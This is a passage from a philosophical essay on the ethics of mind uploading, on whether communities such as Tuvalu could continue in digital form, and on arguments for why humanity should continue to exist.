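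The rule gives a sensible answer for a stored file. A climber who makes a backup before an expedition and erases it after coming home safely has destroyed something that never had an experience, and she still has everything it contained. The rule works less well if somebody has run the backup for a month, because the backup then has a month of its own experience to lose and may have views about being erased. The rule would also seem to make killing Ruth at the moment of an exact scan a minor matter, which Aaronson does not claim. It explains why murder is wrong by what society loses. Society might lose very little if it kept the copy, but Ruth would still have a complaint.

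### Who can agree to it

If Ruth asks for a destructive scan, she may release the clinic from its duty not to kill her. (In most countries the law would not accept her consent as a defence to murder, though some let doctors help dying patients to end their lives.) Her consent can change whether the clinic wrongs her, but not whether the upload is conscious or whether it is Ruth. She may therefore turn out to have agreed either to be rescued or to die.

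| Person | Can anyone release the clinic? | If the upload is the same person | If the upload is somebody new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying volunteer | Yes, she can | The clinic has rescued her | She has given up her last days, and the clinic has not wronged her |
| Healthy volunteer | Yes, but she can't waive what she owes her children | She lives on in another form | She has died decades early at her own request |
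| Unwilling adult | No | She has survived an assault that destroyed her body | The clinic has murdered her |
| Child | Parents can accept a treatment in the child's interests, which might cover a dying child but not a healthy one | A dying child has a future, and a healthy one has lost a body for no good reason | A dying child loses a little time, and a healthy one loses a whole life |
| Population that nobody asked | No, because each person holds a separate claim | Everyone survives, and the uploaders have wronged them all | Everyone is dead |

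Whether the volunteers release the clinic from its duty to them depends on what the clinic tells them. If the clinic promises Ruth that she will wake up in the computer and she doesn't survive, she never agreed to what happened. An honest consent form would have to state that nobody knows whether she will survive, and let her change her mind until the scan begins.

The original person's consent also doesn't settle what others may do to the upload. If the upload is Ruth, it can withdraw from arrangements she accepted, just as she could have. If it is a new person, it remembers signing the consent form but has not itself consented. Even if this new person is glad to exist, it can't release the clinic from a duty to Ruth, who died.

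The last row of the table is the hardest for a defender of continuity. Suppose a government uploads everyone overnight into a perfect model of the world, and they wake up and go to work. If continuity is all that matters, nothing bad has happened to them, even though the government destroyed millions of bodies without asking their owners, many of whom would have refused. A majority vote would not have justified this, since a neighbour's vote can't give up Ruth's claim over her body.

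*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the digital minds that people allow to exist. One possible standard is a ban on attempts to simulate living people without their consent. Another is a right to leave certain conditions permanently, so that nobody could reload a copy that had objected to being reloaded.

The ban would protect the unwilling adult and the population that was never asked from having copies of them run. As worded, it covers simulation but not scanning, so somebody could still make a scan and keep it for later use. It also protects only the living, so a company could wait for Ruth to die before starting her copy, although she might object just as strongly to that. A fuller rule would also require her agreement to the scan and let her limit how many copies anyone could run and for what purpose.

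### The state of emulation and preservation

All these cases suppose that uploading works. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), uploading needs recordings of brain activity, a map of the brain's structure, and a working model with some form of body. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Mapping has gone further. Researchers have mapped the wiring of fly brains. They have also imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to show the connections between neurons, but they are still checking the zebrafish maps. Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known activity in its circuits.

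Mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, according to a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate reported in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has been reducing this labour, but a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

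Someone who is dying now can't wait that long, so Hayworth argues for preserving brains until the technology arrives. Technicians would pump chemicals through the blood vessels to fix proteins and fats in place, then replace the water with resin and harden it. The brain could then sit on a shelf for a century before anyone sliced and scanned it. Writing in 2010, he took the chemistry from textbook protocols that laboratories did not usually apply to whole brains. He also complained that cryonics organisations, which store the dead at very low temperatures, had not shown in open journals that their methods preserved neural circuits throughout a brain.

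Hayworth bases his argument that a preserved person could survive on a real operation. To repair some aneurysms, surgeons cool the brain until its neurons stop communicating, then halt the blood flow for up to an hour. Patients wake up with their memories. Hayworth imagines a man who refuses the operation because he thinks a brain without activity is dead, and who then dies when the aneurysm bursts. In his view, people who refuse preservation and uploading make the same mistake, because memories, skills and personality lie in the brain's wiring rather than in its moment-to-moment activity.

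The operation is good evidence that a person can survive a pause in brain activity. But the surgeons restart the same brain, while an uploader destroys it and starts something else. An animalist could therefore consistently accept the operation and refuse the upload. Hayworth allows that science supplies only facts, and that each of us must decide what to identify as our true self. If so, someone who identifies with her living body has not necessarily misunderstood the neuroscience, and her refusal to be uploaded deserves as much respect as his consent.

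He also objects that the law forbids starting preservation before legal death, which makes the result much worse. This creates a conflict for a doctor whose patient has a week to live. Starting early would improve the copy, but it would certainly deprive her of that week, and the doubts about uploading make it uncertain whether she would gain anything in return.

### What people think of uploading

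In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 people recruited online to judge a scientist who uploads himself. Tiny robots replace his nerve cells one at a time and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral approval averaged 4.58 among people who believed nothing follows death, 4.21 among people who were uncertain and 3.91 among people who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered approved somewhat less.

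The averages are all close to the middle of the scale. The respondents were native English speakers, and about two-thirds were atheist or agnostic. The analysis was exploratory, and Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may partly reflect attitudes to suicide. They also had the scientist's body die to keep respondents from thinking about two copies, so the study doesn't show what people would say about Ruth. Because the scientist acts alone and wakes up, respondents were judging a free choice that turned out well, and their approval is weak evidence about whether a hospital may upload its patients.

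Supporters of cryonics have thought about the matter for longer and have more reason to hope. In Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, about half said that a simulation made by destructively scanning their brain would be them in the ways they felt mattered. When asked to picture themselves 200 years after a destructive upload, 43 per cent said they would care about that person as much as about themselves now. But about 45 per cent denied that anything non-organic could be conscious, even in principle. Respondents were also asked to imagine waking from suspension to learn that a copy of their mind was running space probes and other machinery. A third of those who found this plausible were very bothered.

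Frozen Futures gives no sample size and acknowledges that some questions were badly designed, including one that asked two things at once. The even split is still striking in a group with so much to gain from believing in uploads. It shows that people can reasonably hope for uploading or reasonably refuse it, which is another argument for leaving the choice to each person.

### A one-in-four chance

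Suppose a patient's doctors think an upload of her has a 0.8 chance of being accurate. If it is accurate, they give it a 0.6 chance of being conscious, and if it is both, a 0.5 chance of being her. Nobody knows the real figures, but these illustrate how the doubts combine. Her chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. There is a 0.20 chance of an inaccurate copy, a 0.32 chance of an accurate copy that is not conscious, and a 0.24 chance of a new person who remembers being her. If her brain had to be stored for a century first, it might be lost or forgotten, which would lower her chance of surviving further.

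For someone who will otherwise die tonight, a 0.24 chance is better than none. If she wants to try uploading, understands the odds, and takes nothing that another patient needs, her doctors have a good reason to help. They should also consider what a damaged upload might suffer and be ready to shut it down if it asks. Uploading would be a last resort, like an experimental drug, and the doctors would have done what they could for her.

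The comparison changes if an operation would save her seven times out of ten. If the doctors operate first and upload her only if the operation fails, her chance of survival is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.24), or about 0.77. If they upload her instead of operating, it is 0.24. A hospital that cancelled operations because it had started scanning patients would take away most of those patients' chance of survival. Even if the upload turned out to be her, the hospital would have had no right to take that risk with her life.

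Even a risky upload could offer more expected years than a body, because it could last much longer. If a healthy woman has 45 years left and an upload would run for a thousand, a 0.24 chance of the thousand is worth 240 years on average. She may accept that bet for herself, though she would be sensible to hesitate, since she is more likely than not to lose everything at once. Others may not accept it for her, because their duty is to protect the life she has, not to arrange the largest expected number of years. Similarly, a trustee who must keep a child's savings safe may not bet them all on a horse, even at generous odds.

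Uploading a whole population would make the bet worse. Suppose the accuracy of each scan varied independently, but the answers to the other two questions, whether a computer can be conscious and whether a copy can be the original, were the same for everybody. With a million people, there would be a 0.3 chance that about 800,000 survived and a 0.7 chance that nobody did. The expected number of survivors is still 240,000, but the most likely result is that everyone dies. The accurate copies would say they felt fine even if that happened.

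## Whether a community can continue in digital form

Suppose uploading works and every resident of a fishing village survives it. If a company then runs each of them on a separate computer and they never meet again, all the villagers are alive but the village no longer exists. Communities also routinely outlive their members. Nobody who lived in the village in 1850 is alive today, but it is still the same village. A digital form could therefore save every member of a community and still end the community, or perhaps continue it after all of them had died.

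### What makes a community the same

Aristotle asked in the *Politics* what makes a city the same city over time. His answer was its constitution, the arrangement by which citizens govern themselves. He thought the same people under a new constitution form a new city, just as the same singers can form a tragic chorus one day and a comic one the next. He didn't think a shared wall was enough, because somebody could build one around the whole Peloponnese without making it a single city. Nor did he think a city's identity depended on having the same inhabitants, since they come and go like the water in a river.

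Few people today would say that France became a different community whenever it changed its constitution. A community might instead continue through its members, as long as each generation raises or admits the next. It might also continue through its language, its land, or how its members fish, worship and bury their dead. Or it could depend on recognition, remaining the same community as long as its members regard one another as belonging to it and outsiders treat them accordingly.

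A people's language, land, institutions and identity usually go together, but one can exist without another. Most Irish people speak English at home but have not become English. In 1945, after decades of phosphate mining, the British colonial administration moved most of the people of Banaba, a Pacific island, to Rabi in northern Fiji. *Small Island Digital States* (Di Fonzo 2025) describes how they kept a Banaban identity despite losing their land, and still run organisations that keep up their culture. Estonia's e-residency scheme, by contrast, gives foreigners a link to the country's institutions but not much else. *Digital Tuvalu* (Rothe, Boas and colleagues 2024) describes how the scheme lets them open businesses through Estonian government websites. Estonia hoped to attract up to ten million e-residents, but they have no right to enter the country, and few people would call them Estonians.

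Communities also divide more easily than people do. If half a village emigrates and founds another with the same feasts and surnames, it doesn't much matter which is the original. A woman with two successors presents a puzzle because she, unlike a village, wants to know which of them, if either, she will be.

None of these elements seems necessary, except perhaps having members. So people can agree on every fact about a community and still disagree about whether it has continued, because they care about different parts of it. A lawyer will look at its government and treaties, while a grandmother may care whether the children can still weave hats.

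### What Tuvalu is building

Tuvalu is a Pacific state of about 11,000 people on nine atolls and reef islands, with 26 square kilometres of land and a highest point about 4.5 metres above the sea. In November 2022 its foreign minister, Simon Kofe, addressed the UN climate conference by video. He appeared to be standing on a beach until the camera drew back and showed that the islet was a computer model. He announced that Tuvalu would become the first digital nation. Nobody plans to make digital copies of Tuvaluans, although some newspapers and websites wrote of a country uploading itself.

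Two employees of the project, Venu Edwin Pedro and Jess Marinaccio, describe its three parts in the Devpolicy Blog's *Hope in Tuvalu's climate change response* (2026). A "digital twin" models the land in three dimensions. A "Digital Ark" stores records of cultural objects and practices. The third part puts government services online, so that people can renew a passport without a long journey and the government could work from elsewhere if everyone had to leave. The Ark is an archive, and the twin simulates a place with nobody in it. Only the online government would involve a community doing anything, and that community would be made up of living Tuvaluans.

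According to the programme's website, Tuvalu.tv, by the end of 2023 surveyors had scanned all 124 islands and islets with lasers and the government had started the archive, but it was still exploring a digital identity system to connect Tuvaluans abroad. Nationality for All's *Digital ID Overview* reports that the government aimed to have the system by 2023 but finds no information confirming its status. The same organisation's *Tuvalu Law* notes that the country has no dedicated data protection legislation, a serious gap in a plan to put a nation's records online.

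In May 2026 the project team told Global Voices that it was partway through consulting the outer islands (*Tuvalu aims to become a 'Digital Nation' amid rising sea levels*, 2026). Workshop participants had made 3D scans of woven hats and pillows, and one resident wanted to record how to build a canoe. In July, *Tuvalu's Digital Nation* (Mortreux and Aselu, 2026) reported that the government was beginning to implement the programme. Nearly four years after Kofe's speech, Tuvalu had a detailed scan of its land and the beginnings of an archive. None of these accounts describes a government that could already run from abroad.

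### Statehood and fishing rights

A digital copy contributes much more to some of the programme's aims than to others, and least to legal statehood. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Tuvalu.tv presents the digital replica as a new "defined territory", but Tuvalu's amended constitution of 2023 instead declares that the state "shall remain in perpetuity", whatever climate change does to its physical territory. It also defines the country's area by fixed coordinates that include its waters.

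Vaha (2025) explains in *Indigenous values in international law and politics* that international law already presumes that an established state continues through large changes in its land, people or government. The claim that a state is permanent goes further, and she calls it controversial. Tuvalu can write this claim into its constitution but can't make other states accept it, so it asks every country that forms relations with it to recognise its statehood as permanent.

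Tuvalu.tv lists twelve joint statements to this effect, including ones with Kosovo and Taiwan, whose own statehood many countries do not recognise. It adds the 18 members of the Pacific Islands Forum, removes five duplicates, and counts 25 countries that have recognised Tuvalu's "digital sovereignty". That total is too high, because Tuvalu is itself one of the 18, and the Forum declared that its members' statehood would continue despite rising seas, which is not the same as recognising a digital state.

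In its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice said that if an established state loses one of its constituent elements, this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood", as quoted in IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). Prema and Ov (2025), in *Climate Change, Statelessness, and Digital Sovereignty*, take the Court to have confirmed that statehood survives the loss of land, even if the people are displaced too. The Court's wording is more cautious, because "not necessarily" leaves room for a state to end and the sentence concerns the loss of one element. If the sea covered Tuvalu and its people scattered, both its territory and its permanent population would be in doubt.

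The opinion still helps Tuvalu, though it is not binding, and its help doesn't depend on the digital twin. A working digital government would be more useful than the twin because it would preserve another of the four elements of statehood and give other states somebody to deal with. Governments in exile have often kept their recognition, as Prema and Ov point out, although most of them hoped to return to land that still existed.

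A coastal state usually measures its waters from the low-tide line and controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles out. If the line moves as the coast erodes, the waters may shrink with it, so Tuvalu has fixed its coordinates. A scan may be useful evidence of where the islands were, but the coordinates matter more. Vaha reports that a study group of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, considered both fixed and moving lines compatible with the law of the sea. She also discusses Moore's argument that a people could keep its fishing rights after losing its state, because the right of self-determination belongs to the people and not to their government. Vaha suspects that he reads too much into the treaty.

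### Emigrants, memory and publicity

Many Tuvaluans may move abroad even if the sea does not force them to. Under the Falepili Union treaty, which Tuvalu and Australia signed in 2023, 280 Tuvaluans a year can obtain permanent residence in Australia without giving a reason. The first ballot was in 2025. That is about 2.5 per cent of the population a year, so if every place were filled and nobody came back or had children, the islands would be empty in around forty years. The treaty also states that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite rising seas. In exchange, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before entering a security partnership with any other country. Rothe and colleagues report criticism in Tuvalu and the region that this ties Tuvalu's sovereignty to Australian interests.

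Digital services are most clearly useful for keeping a community connected. A nurse who has moved to Brisbane could use them to vote in Tuvalu, register her baby there and talk to her cousins. Kelesoma Saloa, who had lived in New Zealand for more than ten years, told the *Guardian* he was enthusiastic about a digital twin as a way of engaging more deeply with his homeland. But a network can connect emigrants only if there are still people for them to reach. Saloa has a living community to engage with, but his grandchildren might not if everyone had scattered and only the model of the islands remained.

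The cultural archive can preserve memories while letting families control who sees them. The team told Global Voices that the Ark needs different levels of security, because some people will want only their relatives or their own community to see what they contribute. But an archive can't keep a culture in practice. One young Tuvaluan asked the project to preserve knowledge about weaving *pulou*, the local hats, partly because people in Tuvalu no longer actively use it. A scan can record a hat's shape and a film can show how to make one, but the craft will die out if nobody learns it, whether or not the islands flood. In PreventionWeb's *Tuvalu preserves history online as rising seas threaten existence*, James Ellsmoor similarly warns of losing aspects of culture that depend on a physical place and on people meeting one another.

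The programme is also meant to put pressure on polluting countries. Accenture, which built the first version of the digital islet, says Kofe's speech reached more than 2.1 billion people. This is a contractor's figure for its own project, and reaching people is much easier than persuading their governments to cut emissions.

### Tuvaluan objections and the case for a last resort

Some Tuvaluans think the publicity does harm. In 2023 Enele Sopoaga, the opposition leader and a former prime minister, objected that the proposal wrongly implies Tuvalu will disappear and has no basis in international law. Maina Talia, a climate campaigner who became a government minister in 2024, feared it would signal to other countries that "it's okay if Tuvalu drowns", because its people could go to New Zealand or Australia. He doubted that Tuvaluans could practise their culture in another country.

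Kofe has said that the digital nation would exist alongside the islands and would represent Tuvalu only if the islands were lost. Pedro, who says he doesn't want to migrate, writes in the Devpolicy Blog that the project is about staying. The government's other policies support his account. It has reclaimed 16 hectares from the sea, and Tuvaluans have planted 116,000 mangroves since 2006. The reclaimed land equals only about 0.6 per cent of the country's land area, but a government resigned to leaving would have little reason to create it.

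Sopoaga's worry about the message still has some support. Mortreux and Aselu, who defend the programme, admit that the government has at times reinforced the image of a sinking nation. They also cite a study in which despairing stories about Tuvalu's future affected Tuvaluans' mental health more than the rising sea did. But most of those stories came from foreign journalists, and it would be hard for a country to plan for a disaster without mentioning it.

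It is hard to tell how many Tuvaluans take each side. Project staff have interviewed about 30 people and report that interviewees often feel hopeful, but the staff were promoting the project at the time. Di Fonzo interviewed 15 people, mainly academics, campaigners and officials, whose opinions ranged from a "flash in the pan" to a "valuable asset".

Talia's objection is also more than tactical. The Tuvaluan word *fenua* can refer to the land, but Vaha quotes the Tuvaluan theologian Tafue Lusama, who explains that it also includes the people, trees, birds, fish and coral, the spirits of the ancestors, and God. If a community is a *fenua*, its land is part of it, much as the Inuit petitioners described the caribou hunt as part of Inuit life. A model of the island could then help people remember the community, but the community could not continue there.

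Rothe and colleagues, one of whom is the Tuvaluan scholar Taukiei Kitara, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same idea. Because *fenua* is a web of relationships, they think a digital network might sustain some of it, with location technology tying the network to the actual sea and islands. They see the digital and physical projects as parts of one effort. This is persuasive while the islands exist. If they were lost, the ocean, which is also *fenua*, would remain, but it is less clear how much of the web would survive if nobody could fish the reef or visit a grave. EDO (2023), an Australian environmental law organisation, reports Kofe as saying that statehood means more than territory to Tuvaluans because it includes their "culture, history and the spirit of the people", but statehood could include all of these and still depend on territory.

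### What high-emitting states owe

Tuvalu didn't cause the climate change that threatens it. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court found that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its obligations may have to stop the breach, restore what it damaged and pay compensation. Tuvaluans may also have a particular complaint if they lose their homes, just as a factory that poisons a river wrongs the family downstream more directly than the rest of the country.

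Suppose a high-emitting state offers to pay for a perfect digital copy of Tuvalu, including every reef and song. The offer would not reduce the state's emissions, so the state would still have a duty to stop causing harm. It also would not be restitution, which would mean giving the islanders back usable land, perhaps by raising the islands. Parts of it might count as compensation that gives people other means to the same ends, because an online registry can replace a flooded registry office. A virtual beach offered to a family that has lost its home is more like a cruise offered to the bereaved, because the family might enjoy it but would still have nowhere to live.

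The position is worse because Tuvalu is making the copy itself. Even if the copy replaced what was lost, it would not be compensation from those who caused the loss.

Tuvalu's government might accept the rich state's offer and sign away any further claim. That could settle a dispute between the two states, but a government probably can't give up what each Tuvaluan is owed, and Tuvaluans born later will have had no say. The choice would hardly be free if the only alternative was to lose the islands to the sea and receive nothing. Taking an Australian visa doesn't release anybody from a duty to Tuvalu either. The treaty gives priority to Tuvaluans' wish to keep living in their own territory where possible.

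### A language revived from documents

An archive can do a great deal for a community when there are people to use it. The Myaamia, or Miami, lived in and around what is now Indiana until the United States forced many of them to move to Kansas in 1846, and later to Oklahoma. The last fluent speakers of the Myaamia language died around the middle of the twentieth century. But French missionaries had compiled dictionaries of it around 1700, and later visitors had written down stories and word lists. In the 1990s the linguist David Costa worked out the grammar from these records. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, taught himself the language and began speaking it at home with his wife and children. In 2001 the tribe and Miami University in Ohio set up what is now the Myaamia Center, which researches the language and helps the tribe teach it.

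The missionaries wanted converts and were not fulfilling a duty to keep the language alive for the Myaamia. Their dictionaries became valuable to the community three centuries later because Baldwin and others chose to learn from them. If nobody had, the dictionaries would have interested mainly linguists.

The revived language can't be exactly what the last speakers spoke, because Costa had to infer sounds from the spelling habits of Frenchmen, and learners need words for things that nobody had in 1700. But every living language acquires new words and loses old sounds. The people who use this one have a better claim than anyone else to decide what counts as speaking it, even if a strict critic might call it a reconstruction.

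Documents helped the Myaamia recover their language, but they did not bring back the community itself, which had never disappeared. It had lost most of its land and then its last speakers, but it still had families, a government and a name for itself. Tuvalu's archive could serve Tuvaluans in the same way, with the advantage that they are choosing its contents themselves.

### An island with nobody left

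Orrin is an imaginary island where 300 people once had their own dialect, blessed their boats every spring, and met in a council to divide the fishing grounds. The mainland authorities closed the school, families left, and the last islander has just died. Some descendants live on the mainland, but none of them consider themselves Orrin islanders. A foundation uses recordings to build a simulated Orrin with 300 residents, who speak the dialect, bless simulated boats and argue about fishing. In this example, the residents have experiences, and none of them is an uploaded islander.

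Whether Orrin has continued depends on which account of a community is right, and so does what the foundation could fulfil by running it.

| What a community is | Has Orrin continued? | Duties the simulation could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Members who raise or admit the next | No, unless the islanders admitted the residents before dying out | Without that, none owed to the islanders as a group |
| Shared practices | Partly, since the residents bless boats but catch no real fish | Keeping the songs and the blessing in use |
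| Institutions | Only if the old council passed its powers on under its own rules | Running a fund or managing rights that the council handed over |
| Language | Yes, if the residents understand and use the dialect | Keeping the dialect spoken |
| People and their land | No | None, though the model might help someone restore the island |
| Recognition | It depends whether the descendants and others accept the residents | Some of what Orrin was owed, if those with a say agree |

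The first row could change with a little planning. If the last islanders had met some of the residents, taught them, and voted to admit them, the residents would have joined Orrin much as a foreign bride or an adopted child does. A foundation that starts the program ten years after the last funeral can't arrange this, and it may have created a new community very like the old one.

If the foundation had used imitations that feel nothing, the result would be much weaker on the language account, because the program would produce sentences in the dialect but nobody would be telling anyone anything. The same is true of practices. A blessing that no one means is closer to a recording of a blessing, and it would satisfy a museum's duty to show visitors what Orrin was like.

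If the simulated residents are conscious, the foundation could preserve the customs by locking the simulation so that the residents always speak the dialect and bless the boats, but that would treat 300 people as exhibits. If it leaves them free, they may decide within a generation that boats don't need blessing and that the mainland language is more useful. Real islanders were free to do that too, so the community might continue without the customs the foundation had promised to preserve.

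No version of the simulation fulfills the duty the mainland authorities owed the islanders when they closed the school. The authorities failed people who were alive at the time and wanted to bring up their children on Orrin. The simulated residents can't forgive the authorities on the islanders' behalf, although they might be owed something in their own right, such as secure funding for the computer.

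The descendants on the mainland are in a different position. Suppose a great-granddaughter of the last boatbuilder learns the dialect by talking to the simulated residents, moves back with a few friends, and persuades the authorities to reopen the school. People would be living on Orrin again and speaking its dialect to their children. They would still have to decide whether the simulated residents were neighbours, teachers or a detailed archive.

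## Why there should be future human beings

When the last islander on Orrin died, many people still lived on the mainland. If every community emptied in the same way, one woman would be the last human being on Earth, perhaps alongside a large digital society. She need not have killed anyone or broken a promise. The digital society could fulfil an obligation to continue humanity only if such an obligation exists, and philosophers disagree about whether it does and what it protects.

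### People who might never exist

Future people are the obvious candidates for having a claim that humanity continue. Derek Parfit described a difficulty for such claims, called the non-identity problem, which is that choices that decide who will exist seem to harm none of the people who then exist. Suppose a government can bury nuclear waste safely at great expense, or cheaply in a place where it will leak after three centuries. The cheap policy leaves money for railways, which change where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive. By the time of the leak, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. A man who falls ill from the waste at forty, after a life well worth living, can't say that the government made him worse off, because he would never have been born under the safe policy.

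Piet may still have a complaint. He exists and is ill, and perhaps he has a right not to be poisoned even if a cleaner policy would have produced somebody else. But this argument doesn't apply to the people who would have lived if humanity had continued. If the last generation has no children, those people never exist, so they have no complaint and lose nothing by not being created.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) question the assumption that possible people can't have a claim to exist. They draw on Parfit, who thought that being created can be good for someone even though not being created would not have been worse for anyone. If possible people do have such claims, it is hard to see why a possible digital mind with a happy life ahead of it would not have one too, and computers might create such minds much faster than parents have children.

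People might instead owe it to their ancestors to keep humanity going. In a separate paper, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing extinction would wrong those who made sacrifices for posterity. This argument assumes that the dead can be wronged, and it also matters whom they made the sacrifices for. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom might not have considered simulated people suitable beneficiaries.

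If neither the unborn nor the dead have a claim, any obligation to continue humanity is probably not owed to anyone. A substitute might then satisfy that obligation if it supplies whatever the obligation is meant to secure.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether being extinct would be bad.

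On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. A plague that killed everyone would be the worst possible plague because it would have the most victims. If everybody freely chose not to have children and lived out their lives comfortably, nothing bad would have happened. On further-loss views, the empty world afterwards is an additional loss. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. On pro-extinctionist views, the empty world would be better than one with people in it.

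Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. On an equivalence view, killing the last 1 per cent of today's population adds about 80 million deaths to a toll of nearly eight billion. Parfit thought the loss also included everything that later generations would have been and done. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference survival makes seems to be that others will outlive them, and a further-loss theorist has to explain why that matters.

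Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but still thinks that preventing extinction is urgent, because most ways of dying out would be terrible. Knowing that nobody would be left might also bring a despair that ordinary disasters do not, because people could no longer comfort each other with the thought that the world will go on.

The best-known modern pro-extinctionist, David Benatar, argues from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, not having a child prevents suffering and deprives nobody. Critics ask why the absence of pain should count as good when nobody benefits, if the absence of pleasure doesn't count as bad when nobody is deprived. Benatar accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children, and rejects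 killing.

Of these groups, only further-loss theorists think that extinction involves a loss that a digital society might prevent. Equivalence theorists can accept a peaceful, voluntary extinction without one, and would not think that a digital society excused a massacre. Benatar would presumably regret the creation of digital minds that can suffer, for the same reason he regrets births. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres calls the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction", and reserves "final extinction" for cases in which humanity also leaves no successors. Further-loss theorists must therefore say whether the loss occurs with terminal extinction or only with final extinction.

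### The sum of well-being

On the total view, one state of the world is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Future people matter on this view because their lives would add to the total. This ranking creates an obligation only if people ought to bring about the better state, as utilitarians believe.

Torres reports Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years with a constant population and hundred-year lives. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes for a population of about five billion. Torres also cites an estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, more than 10⁴³ times Sagan's figure, if humanity's descendants settled other planets and ran minds on vast computers.

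On the total view, human beings matter only because they can have good lives. An archive adds nothing to total wellbeing by itself, because it has no experiences. Uploaded minds and machine successors could add a great deal, provided they are conscious and their lives go well. If machines could have more good lives than humans, or better ones, replacing humanity might be better on this view.

Many people object that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people, as the philosopher Owen Clifton notes in the abstract of his *Philosophical Quarterly* paper. He adds that a dystopia with enough inhabitants could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet hardly anyone would make sacrifices to bring about the dystopia. Johann Frick argues that if what matters is the number of good lives, it makes no difference whether many trillions of people live all at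 once and then die out, or live in successive generations over a million years. Most people who worry about extinction would not think these equally good.

A defender of the total view can reply to the first objection that almost everyone accepts that a couple have a reason not to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but pain. If a child's future misery counts against creating it, it is odd to deny that its future happiness counts in favour. This argument may show that creating happy people is good, but not that anyone has a duty to do so, still less that doing so could justify letting existing people die.

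### What existing people could object to

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. That person must object for reasons of their own, such as what the act would do to them, and not simply because the principle would lower total happiness in the universe.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this test in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong:

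1. Millions of possible people would never live.
2. Rational life and civilisation would come to an end.
3. People already alive would suffer or die.
4. The prospect or the experience would traumatise them.

She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. The first concerns unborn people, who do not exist to reject anything, and no individual could make the second complaint on their own behalf. Extinction would therefore not be wrong if it harmed no existing person against their will.

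It would be hard to end human reproduction without giving someone reasonable grounds to object. If a few people still wanted children and a government secretly made everyone infertile, they could reasonably object. So could someone who faced old age with no young nurses, or who found the prospect of an empty world unbearable. Robots might look after the old, and machine successors might console people who cared about those machines, but neither would answer the complaint of a woman whom the government had prevented from having a child.

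Beard and Kaczmarek think that nothing in contractualism rules out claims by possible people. A different criticism is that the theory leaves out something important. If the last people put on a farewell concert and died content, many would still think it a pity that there would never be another. A contractualist can agree, because Scanlon meant his theory to cover what people owe to one another, and something can be very bad without wronging anybody. But contractualism then can't explain why the end of music would be bad, and anyone who thinks people ought to prevent it needs another justification.

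### Reason and responsibility

An alternative view is that human beings matter because they can act for reasons. Hans Jonas gave a strong version of this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He argued that human beings are the only creatures that we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do. He called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" (quoted in Torres). If they disappeared, other animals might remain, but nobody would have any duties.

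Jonas concluded that people must act so that the effects of their actions are "not destructive of the future possibility of such life", meaning genuine human life. He thought they owe this duty to what he called the idea of humanity, which requires that there be human beings to embody it, and not to the individuals who would live in the future. His view therefore avoids the problem that possible people can't complain, because the duty doesn't depend on their complaints.

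Mere survival is not enough on this view. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a "stupid virus" that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People go on eating and having children, but nobody can use complex language, make music or discover anything. A total utilitarian might be satisfied if the infected were happy enough. For Jonas, nobody would be capable of responsibility, so humanity would have lost what made its survival a duty.

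The main objection is that the capacity to have duties doesn't seem to create a duty to preserve that capacity. Being able to keep promises doesn't oblige anyone to make them, and if nobody made any, nobody would break one. Jonas answers that a world containing responsibility is better than one without it, and that this goodness creates an obligation for anyone who can recognize it. He supports this with a theory of nature in which living things have purposes and purpose is good in itself. A reader who rejects that theory may still agree that a world without moral agents would be worse, but Jonas needs the stronger conclusion that humanity has no right to choose its own extinction.

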